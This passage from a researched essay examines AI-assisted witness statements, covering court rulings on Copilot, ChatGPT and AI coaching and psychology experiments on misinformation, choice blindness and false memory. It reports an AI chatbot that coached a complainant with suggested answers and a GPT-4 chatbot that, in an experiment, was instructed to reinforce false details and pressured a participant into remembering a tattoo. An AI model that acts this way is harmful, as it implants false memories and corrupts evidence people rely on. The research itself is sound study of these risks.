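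The court could reach this outcome because it had the transcript and could separate what the victim had said from what Copilot had made of it. The ruling is less helpful about ordinary drafting, because "in this way" might refer to using Copilot at all or to asking it for tears. Dolan and Hill prefer the second reading and think the court objected to the corruption of the evidence, with AI as the means. They note that judges objected to advocacy in witness statements long before chatbots, as in *JD Wetherspoon v Harris* (2013), where the judge struck out the passages of a statement that argued the case. It would be harder to judge a statement if an officer had given Copilot the same transcript and asked for a fair summary, because Copilot might strengthen the statement by accident and the officer might not notice.

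An Arizona court heard a victim statement that was not based on any account by the victim. Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey dead in a road-rage encounter in 2021. At the sentencing, Pelkey's family played an AI-generated video in which his likeness addressed Horcasitas and the judge in words his sister had written. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* describes the video as probably the first of its kind in a US court. Horcasitas was sentenced to about ten years, but according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… you think?* an appeal court later found the video unreliable and ordered a new sentencing.

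Pelkey was dead, so he couldn't read, correct or adopt a draft. His sister could have told the court in her own voice what she thought he would have said. That would have been a claim about her own beliefs, which she was in a position to know, but the video presented those beliefs as his.

Other American cases concern fabrication. In *Mendones v Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California court threw out a housing dispute after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness testifying. In *Kohls v Ellison* (2025), a federal court in Minnesota excluded an expert's declaration because it cited articles that AI had made up. For someone like Maria, the more likely problem is that drafting changes a witness's genuine account, which neither case involved.

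### Godwin v Godwin

The English burial dispute is closer to everyday use. The High Court's *William Quentin Godwin v Jason Peter Godwin* (2026) records that Jason Godwin and his former wife, Lucie, said ChatGPT had only helped with grammar, spelling and presentation. They also claimed that it had not added, removed or rearranged any words, which is hard to reconcile with its having helped with grammar.

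Without the first drafts, the judge had to reason from the circumstances. Both witnesses struck him as sophisticated, and a word processor's grammar checker would have met the need they described. Both statements also called ChatGPT a "digital assistant", which is not how people usually talk. He could not rule out that ChatGPT had contributed the phrase, or that Jason had chosen it to obscure his use of AI, so he treated their evidence cautiously.

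The judge did not find that ChatGPT had changed any particular claim, and he did not exclude the statements, though lawyers have sometimes overstated his ruling. He had other reasons to be wary of Jason, who had made unfounded allegations to his confused and elderly father in a recorded phone call. Lucie was the only witness he treated with caution solely because of ChatGPT.

The judge was considerably harder on a human drafter. A month before he died, the father signed a letter asking a French court to cancel a ruling about his guardianship. It contained sentences such as "I voluntarily travelled with my eldest son" and made a legal argument about jurisdiction. That son, William, said he had typed it at his father's dictation and suggested perhaps three phrases. But in a conversation William had secretly recorded six days earlier, his father struggled to express himself and, towards the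 end, had forgotten something William had told him near the beginning. The letter also resembled William's own writing in the case. The judge was sure that William had composed it alone, was not satisfied that his father had understood it, and gave it no weight.

The judge gave no weight to a signature on a text that the signer could not have composed and may not have understood. He was so certain about the letter partly because the recordings showed how the father spoke. Samples of Jason's and Lucie's speech could not settle the matter in the same way, because both were capable of writing their own statements.

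In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Khan* (2024), a judge in the Australian Capital Territory also reasoned from an odd phrase. In a character reference, the offender's brother said he had known him personally and professionally for an extended period. An employer might write that, but a brother would normally mention that he was the man's brother and had known him all his life. The judge suspected that a language model had helped to write the reference and gave it little weight. Such oddities are useful clues, but nothing in Maria's draft sounds unlike a witness.

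Questioning the signer is not a dependable substitute for having the first draft. julia507's *AI in the family courts* relays an account of *M v F* (2026), an English family case in which a witness faced long and detailed questions about how AI had helped with a statement. The judge was still not entirely clear about the process afterwards. Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026) advises Queensland lawyers to keep the first draft in case someone later has to show that tidying the statement added nothing false.

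### R v FGD

AI can also affect evidence that a witness gives aloud. The Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026) arose from a rape trial in which the complainant was the only prosecution witness. Partway through cross-examination, the complainant went home, searched cloud storage and came back with screenshots to show where they had been on the night in question. The defence asked for the whole phone, and the download revealed two documents containing a summary of the complainant's account, followed by 24 questions a defence lawyer was likely to ask, with suggested answers. The introduction included a promise to show "how strong and consistent your account actually is". The complainant said they had "put stuff into AI" to prepare for court.

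English law allows witness familiarisation, which is explaining how a trial works, but prohibits coaching a witness on the evidence. The reasons in the leading case, *R v Momodou* (2005), are much like Leggatt's. Even a trainer who knows nothing about the events may lead a witness to sense which parts of an account are unhelpful, and an honest witness may then shift the emphasis without realising it. That description of a trainer fits a chatbot well. The trial judge decided that the documents amounted to coaching, whether by AI or by a person, and that a fair trial had become impossible, so he halted the case.

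The Court of Appeal reversed that decision and ordered a retrial. The complainant had given their main evidence in a recorded police interview, apparently years before using AI, so the AI's suggestions could have influenced only their answers in cross-examination. The court also saw an advantage in the coach being an AI, because the jury could read everything it wrote. Human coaching usually happens in private, and no one can establish exactly what the coach said.

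That second point depends on the documents surviving, and the missing drafts in *Godwin* show how easily they can be lost. The case is also a weaker precedent on coaching than some summaries suggest. The prosecution never disputed that the documents were coaching, and the court did not know what the complainant had typed to produce them, so it did not have to decide where familiarisation ends and coaching begins when the adviser is a chatbot. A witness can presumably ask a chatbot what cross-examination is like, but one that knows the details of the case may suggest answers without being asked.

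The court nonetheless warned that all witnesses "should be firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare their evidence. In an extreme case, a judge might have to consider excluding it. Complainants in sexual cases who use AI also risk giving investigators a reason to search more of their private lives. Dechert mentions a civil case from the same year, *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta*, in which the High Court rejected a witness's evidence entirely after finding he had used smart glasses while testifying.

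### The case for allowing AI help

The judge in *Godwin* saw "no good reason" for two sophisticated people to use ChatGPT, but many witnesses do have one. Doughty Street's *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* sets out the argument that AI could help people with learning difficulties or limited education express themselves more clearly, and so could help the court. Word processors already suggest phrases, and lawyers already help clients complete their statements. If the rules allow a solicitor to organise a rambling account but forbid software from doing so, people who can't afford a solicitor are worse off.

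The Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary in England and Wales, told a parliamentary committee in June 2026 that many judges find AI-assisted submissions from people without lawyers more helpful and easier to digest, according to CMS. But submissions present arguments, which don't require first-hand knowledge. A clearer witness statement about Maria's accident helps the court only if it is still her account.

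Small claims are a more direct precedent. According to CMS, Garfield AI, a regulated law firm built on AI, won its first trial in May 2026, over a freelancer's unpaid fees. A barrister presented the case, but Garfield had prepared the paperwork, including the witness statements. The firm handles claims worth up to £10,000, for which the rules on the format of witness statements are much less strict. Without an AI-drafted statement, someone owed a few hundred pounds in fees may well not bring a claim.

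The rules already contain a better model for witnesses with limited English, who should make their statements in their own language, accompanied by a translation. The Civil Justice Council asked in its interim report whether courts should accept publicly available machine translation if the party names the tool. Anyone who doubts the translation can check it against the original. The same approach would work for a witness who writes poorly. Maria could file her own few sentences, or a recording of them, along with the tidier version.

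The people who most need help with writing are also the worst placed to check it without the original. Someone who struggles to read formal English may not notice that "Tom said" has become "I saw", and may assume that the computer knows how a statement ought to sound. This is a stronger reason to give such people better tools and a human reader than to forbid them help. The working group took a similar view of people without lawyers. In its interim report, it said that they would inevitably use AI and that discouraging them was undesirable. In its final report, it called for urgent guidance.

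New Law Journal's *AI in the dock* reports an argument by Alan Ma, of Birmingham City University, that judges have begun to discount submissions merely because they look like ChatGPT's work, and that this suspicion harms honest users, especially those without lawyers. *Godwin* gives his argument some support, because the judge might never have asked about AI if Jason and Lucie had not disclosed it, in coy terms, by mentioning a "digital assistant".

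### Detection, and the cases nobody sees

The practical objection to a ban is that it would be hard to enforce. The Doughty Street article doubts that software or readers can reliably tell whether AI helped to write a legal document, or how much, unless someone admits it, there is a clear audit trail, or the text contains an obvious sign. The article still maintains that witness evidence should be the witness's own, but warns that parties could end up in expensive side disputes over who used which AI tools.

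A declaration helps a little. It prompts the lawyer to ask and the witness to think, and a witness who knowingly signs a false one takes an additional risk, though a liar will sign it anyway. It will probably help most with honest people who didn't know that asking ChatGPT to make a statement "sound more professional" could matter.

AI use is hard to detect, which also limits what anyone can learn from the cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use, according to *Поліцейський з Англії попросив ШІ написати показання так, щоб суддя заплакав* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес that relays The Guardian's reporting. The count includes cases involving invented precedents and non-existent laws as well as witness evidence. It is a minimum, and it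 can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many statements AI helped to write.

The known cases surfaced largely by luck. The documents in *FGD* came to light because the complainant produced screenshots about something else, and ChatGPT came up in *Godwin* because the witnesses mentioned it. Most civil claims settle before a judge hears any evidence, and judgments don't discuss plausible sentences that nobody challenged. The reported cases therefore probably overrepresent blatant misuse, such as the officer's request for tears, and underrepresent small changes, such as "about half five" becoming "5:30 pm". They also provide almost no evidence about statements that AI helped to write accurately, because courts have no reason to mention the AI's role in them.

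## Experiments on memory and altered statements

Leggatt warned in *Gestmin* that a witness's memory can come to be based on the statement instead of the event. This could happen to Maria if she misses a claim in the draft that isn't hers and the claim then alters her memory. Psychologists have run experiments on both steps, mostly without AI.

### The misinformation effect

The misinformation effect occurs when misleading information received after an event changes what people report about it. Elizabeth Loftus, the psychologist most closely associated with the effect, published a classic demonstration with John Palmer in 1974. They showed 45 students films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted" each other, varying the verb between students. A graph in Lumen Learning's *Problems with Memory* shows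 average estimates of about 41 mph for "smashed" and 32 mph for "contacted".

In a second experiment, 150 people watched a film of a crash and came back a week later to say whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none. Of the 50 who had read "smashed" in a question about speed the week before, 16 said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 whose question said "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had answered no question about speed.

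The speed estimates prove little on their own, since someone who is unsure may take the verb as a hint. The reports of glass are harder to explain that way because the question about speed hadn't mentioned glass. Apparently a violent verb suggested a violent crash, which led people to remember glass. But two-thirds of the "smashed" group still correctly said there was none, and some people in the other groups reported glass too.

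Choosing verbs is a large part of a drafter's job. Maria heard "a bang", but if her assistant writes that the van "slammed into" the cyclist, she may later remember more damage than she saw, even if she never repeats the phrase.

### Source monitoring

Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay gave the most influential explanation in *Source Monitoring* (1993). Source monitoring is how people judge where a memory came from. On their account, people infer the source from the memory's qualities rather than from a stored label such as "seen" or "read". These qualities include the amount of visual detail, whether there is a place and time, and any traces of the effort of imagining or working something out. The judgement is usually quick and correct, but it goes wrong when a memory from one source has the qualities typical of another.

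Maria might read "The driver appeared distracted" and imagine a man looking down at his lap. A month later, the image may remain while her memory of reading the sentence has faded. She would expect to have an image like this if she had seen the driver.

People can also check a memory by reasoning about it. Maria might think, "I was on my phone until I heard the bang, so I can't have seen his face." Her assistant deleted the details that would prompt this kind of reasoning, "on my phone" and "Tom said". If the theory is right, she loses useful reminders when she rereads her statement without them.

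### Making up an answer under pressure

An assistant's questions can also do harm if the signer feels obliged to answer them. In a study of what psychologists call forced fabrication, Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza (1998) showed children and college students a film clip, then asked them about events that weren't in it and insisted that they answer, even if they had to guess. A week later, participants of all ages claimed to have seen some of the things they had made up, the younger children most often.

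Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza (2008) pressed people who had watched a film to invent whole events, with characters and actions that the film never showed. The participants resisted strongly, and few had developed false memories after a week. But after eight weeks, they freely reported their inventions nearly half the time, including some that they had correctly rejected at the one-week test.

These experiments are relevant to an assistant that keeps asking what the driver was doing, or an online form that requires an answer. They are weaker evidence about what happens when Maria reads a finished draft, because the assistant has already invented the details for her. The delay matters in both situations, because civil cases often take more than a year to reach trial, and a signer who rejects a false detail in the first week may no longer reject it by then.

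### When people read altered versions of their own answers

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give some of them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. According to *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018), people noticed the switch only 26% of the time, and some justified their choice by pointing to details, such as earrings, that only the wrong photograph contained. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

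In *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, Cochran (2015) applied the idea to witnesses. The thesis, supervised by Loftus, describes the first of two experiments published together in 2016, in a paper that introduced the term "memory blindness." 180 students watched an online slideshow in which a man steals a woman's wallet. After about 15 minutes of personality questionnaires, they answered ten questions, such as how tall the thief was, each on a 15-point scale. After another break, they saw their answers again, but the program had moved three of them by four points. A student who had put the thief at 5 feet 10 inches might now read that the answer had been 6 feet. Half the students believed the answers were their own, and half believed they came from another participant. Later, everyone answered the same questions again.

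The students gave exactly the same answer as before to 59% of the unaltered questions, but to only 39% of the altered ones. When an answer to an altered question changed, it moved towards the program's alteration 81.5% of the time. So about half of all answers to altered questions moved towards the alteration, while about a fifth of answers to unaltered questions moved in any given direction. The average movement was only about one point, a quarter of the size of the alteration.

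It is unclear how many students noticed. When Cochran asked whether anything had seemed odd, only 4% mentioned anything close to the real purpose. The figure rises to 36% if it includes everyone who reported any oddity or picked the true purpose from a list of four, but about a quarter would have picked it by guessing. Half the students thought they were reading a stranger's answers, so they had no reason to object to an unfamiliar one. These figures are weak evidence of how often Maria would catch a change to her own account.

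The second experiment measured this better. Participants watched a man steal a car stereo, picked him out of a six-person line-up, and then explained their choice while looking at a face that some of them had not chosen. Over half missed the switch. When Cochran and colleagues showed the line-up again, 54% of those who had missed it chose a different person, compared with 13% of those who had noticed. People who noticed may have remembered the thief better to begin with, so this difference doesn't prove that noticing protects a memory.

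In *Self-delivered misinformation*, Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) ran a similar experiment face to face. They showed 54 volunteers a four-minute film of a kidnapping and asked them to mark on a scale how much they agreed with 20 statements, such as "The older man wears glasses". While one experimenter kept each volunteer busy, the other used hidden stickers to move three of the marks, usually by more than half the scale. The first experimenter then read out each altered answer and asked the volunteer to justify it.

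The volunteers corrected 61% of the altered answers and accepted 39%. Nearly three-quarters of the volunteers accepted at least one. In a later questionnaire, 68% of the accepted answers had changed in the direction of the alteration, while only 19% of the unaltered answers had changed at all.

Even people who caught an error seldom suspected tampering. Only three said during the discussion that an answer wasn't theirs, and others blamed themselves, including one who apologised for being "sloppy". Their corrections were also incomplete, as 64% of their new marks on the scale lay closer to the altered answer than the original mark had been, though typically by a small distance. Similarly, someone who strikes out "5:30 pm" may replace it with "just before half past five" rather than return to "about half five".

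The volunteers were more likely to catch the larger alterations. They missed some alterations because they reinterpreted the altered answers. One volunteer, shown an answer implying that the older man might have driven the car away, explained that the man jumped in but wasn't the driver. A signer can do the same with an ambiguous sentence in a draft, taking "I saw the collision" to mean "I was there when it happened". An investigator who reads the sentence literally will believe that the signer watched the cars collide.

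Changes were easier to notice in these experiments than in an AI draft because the experimenter read each answer aloud and demanded a reason for it. Most people give less attention to a page they are about to sign. But the experimenters had also made the changes harder to notice by disguising them as the volunteers' own handwriting, whereas Maria knows that an assistant has rewritten her words.

### Why the rates vary so much

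Other experiments have found far less blindness. In a field study by Anna Sagana, Melanie Sauerland and Harald Merckelbach, people who had spoken briefly to two strangers in the street missed about 40% of the switches when they later reviewed their line-up choices. When the same researchers used films of staged crimes, blindness was absent or reached only 6%. Of 37 people who returned the next day, two changed their choice, and neither chose the substituted face. Stille and colleagues describe both results and are surprised that their own rate was so much higher.

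Poor memory seems to explain some of the variation. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that, in the field study, people who had identified the strangers correctly were more likely to report the switch at the end, but those who objected on the spot had been no more accurate than those who missed it. So people who remember an event well may still not notice a change in the record of it. Maria could remember the van perfectly well and still miss an error in her statement because she trusts what is written.

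Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2017), in *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements*, used prose, which is closer to real drafting. Participants watched a film of a mock crime, wrote a statement about it, and faced covert changes to that statement after several minutes, 48 hours or a month. The researchers expected writing to help participants notice the changes, since people can monitor their writing as they produce it. As the title indicates, witnesses still failed to detect manipulations. Someone who dictates a few sentences to an assistant has done less of that monitoring than someone who wrote the whole statement.

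Drafts also change how sure a signer sounds, and people can misremember how sure they were. Greenspan and Loftus, in *Eyewitness Confidence Malleability*, misled some people about how confident they had been when they picked someone from a line-up. When the feedback overstated their confidence, they later remembered being more confident than they had said. Remembered confidence also rose over time in people who received no feedback. If an assistant removes "about" and "I think" from Maria's statement, she may come to believe that she was certain at the time. The researchers recommend recording a witness's confidence verbatim when the witness first identifies someone, before anything can inflate it.

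A criminal case from Oregon shows how serious this can become, though it can't establish a cause. In 2003, Sheryl Hilde survived a campsite shooting that killed her husband. According to Cochran and colleagues, police asked her leading questions in hospital while she was medicated and couldn't speak, and she indicated that the gunman was a man she had seen at the campsite earlier. Weeks later she had no memory of that interview, but officers had her review her answers, and she came to remember Samuel Lawson as the gunman. At his trial she said she "always knew it was him". The jury convicted him, but prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014.

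### A memo from the company's lawyer

Most of this research concerns crimes. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), whose court administers commercial arbitrations, commissioned the psychologist Kimberley Wade to test whether business witnesses are similarly vulnerable. ICC's *The Accuracy of Fact Witness Memory in International Arbitration* (2020) reports the results for 316 adults, many of them lawyers.

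The participants read about a printing company that had hired a flooring company to lay new tiles. Some imagined running the printing company, others imagined running the flooring company, and a control group imagined neither. They read a transcript of a meeting at the printing plant and learned that the visitors had bypassed the factory floor. About two days later, they learned that the tiles had cracked under machines that workers rolled around. Some then read a memo from their own company's lawyer. The printing company's lawyer falsely claimed that the flooring company's staff had been able to watch the machines moving, while the flooring company's lawyer correctly wrote that they had not.

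Wade asked everyone to answer honestly from memory whether the flooring company's representative had had an opportunity to see the machines being moved. The results were:

| Group | No (correct) | Yes | Do not remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59% | 20% | 21% |
| Printing company, no memo | 43% | 13% | 43% |
| Printing company, false memo | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| Flooring company, no memo | 66% | 13% | 21% |
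| Flooring company, true memo | 78% | 15% | 7% |

The false memo raised the share of people who gave its version from 13% to 51%. It seems to have worked mostly on people who would otherwise have admitted that they couldn't remember, and Maria is in the same position about the driver.

The true memo made people more accurate, but it also reduced "do not remember" answers from 21% to 7%. Average confidence was 86 out of 100 among those who read it, compared with 69 among those who didn't. A tribunal would probably find such witnesses impressive, though some were presumably repeating what their lawyer had told them. A draft that happens to be right can therefore make a witness seem to remember independently, just as a wrong one can, and nobody will have a reason to look for the source.

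Wade also asked whether the printing company had agreed to a surcharge. The imagined role made no statistically significant difference on this question, perhaps because it was so hard that even the control group did little better than chance. Another limit of the experiment is that participants read a transcript instead of attending a meeting. Some may also have answered as they thought a loyal director should, despite the instruction to be honest.

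The ICC also summarises research on people who write a one-sided version themselves. Barbara Tversky and Elizabeth Marsh (2000) had participants read a story about two roommates, each of whom was sometimes fun and sometimes annoying. Some then wrote a letter recommending or complaining about one of them. When they later tried to recall the original story accurately, they remembered more of the details that suited their letter and wrongly attributed other such details to the roommate they had written about. Writing an angry complaint to the van's owner unaided may also affect what Maria remembers, so her memory after using an assistant should be compared with her memory after writing alone.

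In another experiment the ICC describes, Wade and colleagues falsely told participants that the person beside them had cheated in a gambling task, then asked them to sign a statement saying they had seen it. A fifth of the participants signed, knowing that the other person would face disciplinary action, and those who had watched a doctored video of the cheating were more likely to sign. Some may have come to remember the cheating, while others may have trusted the evidence and signed for something they believed but hadn't witnessed. Maria would also be vouching for something she believed but hadn't witnessed if she trusted Tom and let "I saw a white van run a red light" stand.

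### Statements written by police officers

Police officers wrote first-person statements for witnesses long before they had Copilot, so their past cases can show how often signers accept a drafter's errors. In *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (2022), Rebecca Milne and colleagues compared transcripts of 15 real interviews with the statements the interviewing officers wrote. The statements omitted some details, distorted others and included information the witnesses hadn't mentioned, but the witnesses had signed them as accurate.

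Fifteen interviews are too few to establish a rate, and some witnesses may have noticed the errors but signed anyway because they thought the difference too small to raise with a police officer. Still, the interviews are the closest evidence from practice that adoption is a weak check on a draft.

Supposedly verbatim notes can have similar faults. Michael Lamb and colleagues (2000) compared investigators' notes of 20 interviews with alleged victims of child abuse against audio recordings. The notes omitted a quarter of the relevant details the children gave and more than half of what the interviewers said. They also tended to attribute details to more open questions than the ones that had produced them, so a reader would have underestimated how far the interviewer had led the child. If an AI draft of Maria's statement keeps her answers but discards the assistant's questions, a reader likewise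 can't tell how far the assistant led her.

Neither study tested whether anyone's memory changed afterwards, and neither concerns deliberate rewriting. Scientific American's *Do You Suffer from Memory Blindness?* connects Cochran's experiments to a case of deliberate rewriting, the alteration of 164 police statements after the Hillsborough football stadium disaster of 1989.

### Chatbots that mislead witnesses

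Experiments with AI have so far mostly concerned conversation. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery at a shop. One group of 50 did some filler tasks and then took a memory test. The other three groups first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was about a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

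One of these groups answered the questions in an online survey. Another answered them in a chat window, where a scripted "AI police chatbot" asked each question without responding to the answers. The last group used a GPT-4 chatbot that did respond. Its instructions were to treat a false answer to a misleading question as consistent with the evidence and add supporting detail. When one participant agreed that there had been a camera where the car stopped, the chatbot praised the answer and said the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle.

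In the memory test, participants rated statements about the video on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Chan and colleagues counted any answer above the midpoint on the five critical questions as a false memory. The control group had false memories on 10.8% of those questions, the survey group on 21.6%, the scripted chatbot group on 26.8% and the GPT-4 group on 36.4%. These are shares of answers, though the paper sometimes describes them as shares of people. Compared with the scripted questions alone, GPT-4's responses thus added nearly half a false memory per person on average.

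One participant told the GPT-4 chatbot that they weren't sure there had been a robber with a tattoo, and in fact there hadn't been one. The chatbot replied that this didn't match its records and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the detail. The participant later reported seeing the tattoo. An assistant drafting a statement wouldn't normally argue like this, but it could apply a milder form of the same pressure by including the same invented detail in every revision.

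When the participants retook the test a week later, the GPT-4 group's rate of false memories had hardly changed, at 36.8%, which the paper presents as a sign that the false memories were stable. But the control group's rate had risen from 10.8% to 20.4%, so the GPT-4 group's rate was now less than twice the control group's, down from more than three times. The control group had met the false details only in the first memory test, which asked, for instance, whether they had seen a tattoo, so the questions themselves may have planted the idea. If so, even a neutral-looking checklist after drafting ("Was the driver distracted?") could create false memories.

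The GPT-4 group was also less confident in its false memories, averaging about 1 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.3 for true memories. An investigator who asked participants how sure they were and recorded their answers would have captured some of this difference.

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) used an article instead of a crime video. After reading it, each of 180 participants did nothing further, read an honest or misleading summary, or discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. A draft is more like the summary, because the person only reads it. The result suggests that working through several revisions with an assistant carries a greater risk of false memories than reading a single draft, provided the assistant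 keeps repeating the error.

Overlapping groups of MIT researchers working with Loftus ran both studies, so replications by other laboratories would be valuable. The researchers also planted the false details on purpose, and Chan and colleagues told the chatbot to reinforce them. The experiments therefore estimate what happens after a person encounters a false claim, not how often an ordinary assistant produces one. If false claims are rare in drafts, the overall danger to memory could be small even though each one has a fairly strong effect.

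### Changed reports and changed memories

A person who answers a question differently may still remember the event the same way. Researchers have disagreed about this for almost as long as they have studied the subject. In a 1978 study by Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns, participants watched slides of a red car at a stop sign, read a question that mentioned a yield sign (the American version of a "give way" sign), and then chose which of the two they had seen. Many chose the yield sign. Michael McCloskey and Zaragoza objected in 1985 that this was to be expected even if the question had not changed the original memory. Some participants would never have noticed the stop sign and would pick the sign they had read about, and others might remember both but choose the yield sign because they trusted the experimenter.

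They solved this by leaving the suggested item out of the test. Participants who had seen a hammer and read about a screwdriver now chose between a hammer and a wrench. Misled participants did about as well as the others, which suggests that the misinformation had not erased their memory of the hammer. But many later studies have found that people sometimes sincerely remember seeing suggested items, so the objection doesn't fully explain the effect, though it does mean that a yes-or-no test exaggerates it.

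*Deep distortions in faces and places* gives an example of how unreliable a "yes" can be. Someone who saw a robbery at a petrol station may agree that it was the BP station when asked about BP, but might equally have agreed that it was the Shell if asked about Shell, even though they know there was only one robbery. Chan's critical questions have this weakness because each asks about a single false detail. Chrobak and Zaragoza's results are more convincing in this respect because their participants volunteered the false events.

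People may also want to appear consistent. In the kidnapping experiment, the volunteers completed the final questionnaire directly after defending their altered answers, and Stille and colleagues accept that this limits what the experiment can show about lasting memory. They point out, however, that nearly all the volunteers were willing to contradict at least one answer they had supposedly given minutes earlier.

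At first, it makes little difference to the van driver whether Maria misremembers or merely repeats her statement, because the court hears the same words. The difference matters to anyone trying to correct the statement, because a careful interviewer may be able to recover her original memory if she still has it. Otherwise, the only remaining evidence of what she knew is the account she gave before the draft existed.

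### Warnings and questions about the source

Warnings can help even after people have received misleading information. Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay (2014) reviewed experiments in which researchers told participants, before the memory test, that they had been misinformed. On average, the warning cut the misinformation effect by more than half. Once they had a reason to try, people could evidently still tell some of what they had seen from what they had read.

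These warnings were more specific than the standard notice that an AI assistant can make mistakes. They told people that somebody had misled them about this event, and a drafting tool can't give that warning unless it can identify which claims it added. Users may also start to ignore a general notice that they see every day.

Asking where a memory comes from works similarly. The ICC cites experiments in which people resisted misinformation better when the test asked for the source of each detail, and it advises interviewers to ask about sources instead of just asking whether something happened. "Did you see this, did someone tell you, or did you read it in the draft?" would be more useful to Maria than "Is this correct?" The ICC also advises interviewers to accept "I don't know" as an answer and not to reinforce tentative answers, which is the opposite of what Chan's chatbot did.

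Another common recommendation is to record the account early, but the evidence is mixed on whether this protects memory. Some studies found that people who recalled an event immediately were harder to mislead later. According to Stille and colleagues, others found that early questions made people more suggestible, at least when the later test asked about the same details. Their own volunteers answered a questionnaire right after the film, and this didn't prevent the effect. An early recording is still worth having as a record, even if the witness's memory has since changed.

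### The experiment closest to Maria's case

None of these experiments tested participants' memory after they signed a factual statement that an AI had drafted from their true account, and no such study appears to have been published. Each of the closest studies lacks part of this design. Cochran and Stille altered people's own answers on rating scales, Sagana and colleagues covertly changed written statements, and Chan and colleagues used AI as a hostile interviewer.

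The missing result could differ in either direction. Maria knows that her assistant has rewritten her words, so she may read more critically than a student who has no reason to suspect that the page was altered. But she asked for the draft, it serves her purpose, and the invented driver appears among facts she recognises, much as Cochran's three altered answers appeared among seven accurate ones. A fair test would also need people who write their own statements, since Tversky and Marsh's letter writers distorted their memories even though they wrote without help.

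## Experiments on how writing with AI changes opinions

Statements often contain opinions as well as observations. Suppose Maria's assistant adds, "I believe the van was going too fast." Maria never saw the van moving and has no view on its speed, but the sentence sounds reasonable, so she leaves it in and may come to believe it. If the assistant had misdescribed something she saw, she could check the draft against her memory, but she has no earlier opinion to check this sentence against. Psychologists knew long before AI assistants existed that people tend to move towards positions they put into words. Recent experiments have tested whether this also happens when a language model supplies some of the words.

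### Persuading oneself

In experiments published in 1954 and 1956, Irving Janis and Bert King had students argue for views they didn't hold. Students who improvised a speech moved further towards its position than people who only heard the speech or who read out a prepared text and concentrated on their delivery. Janis and King thought that improvisers convince themselves by thinking up arguments. If so, a person's opinions are more likely to change when they work on a draft with an AI assistant than when they just read one. The advantage of improvising may depend on the subject, since *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change* found it only for a high-importance issue.

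Leon Festinger explained such changes differently. According to his theory of cognitive dissonance, people are uncomfortable holding two thoughts that don't fit together, such as "that was dull" and "I told someone it was fun", and they can relieve the discomfort by deciding that it was fun after all. A good excuse for having said it, such as a large payment, should also ease the discomfort, so the theory predicts that a small payment for saying something false will change a person's opinion more than a large one.

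In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had 71 male Stanford students spend half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told some of them that his usual helper was away, and offered them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was really a student working for the researchers, that the tasks had been enjoyable. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know what anyone had been paid asked the students to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting). The average rating was −0.45 among students who hadn't been asked to praise the tasks, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1.

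Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters found the $20 group slightly more persuasive, if anything. This counts against the explanation Janis and King would have expected, that the students paid $1 had argued harder and convinced themselves. Daryl Bem later offered another explanation, self-perception theory. In this account, people whose feelings are weak work out what they think from what they do, much as an observer would. An observer would presume that someone who praised the pegs for a dollar liked them, and the student could reach the same conclusion without feeling any discomfort.

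The experiment was small, with 20 students per group in the analysis. Festinger and Carlsmith had dropped 11 others, seven of them from the $1 group, including students who refused the money or admitted that the tasks were boring. These students may well have been the least likely to change their minds.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a far larger test, with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. The students wrote arguments for a policy they opposed, usually higher tuition fees, or wrote about something neutral. The experimenters reminded some of those arguing for the policy that they were free to refuse, and simply told the others to begin. Dissonance theory predicts more change among the students who felt free to refuse, because they have less of an excuse for what they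 wrote, but the two groups changed equally. Both ended up slightly less hostile to the policy than the students with the neutral topic, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, but on average they still opposed it.

Writing does seem to move opinion a little, but researchers still dispute why. Students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted than the others, which fits dissonance theory and is harder to explain with Bem's. But the students who felt most conflicted ended up the least favourable to the policy, when relieving the conflict should have made them more favourable. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out that the students had simply persuaded themselves while looking for reasons.

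Tory Higgins and William Rholes described a related effect in *Saying Is Believing* (1978). Students read an ambiguous description of a man, then wrote about him for a reader who supposedly liked or disliked him. They slanted their messages to suit the reader. Later, their own liking for the man and their memory of the description had shifted the same way. Students who had expected to write a message but never did showed no such shift. In later experiments, Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and colleagues found that the effect on memory depended on wanting to share the reader's view, and that it faded when people slanted a message for some other reason, such as payment. Maria might therefore be more affected by a statement she writes for a police officer she trusts than by one for an insurer she is wary of. An AI assistant complicates this further because it may do the slanting for her.

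### An assistant that takes sides

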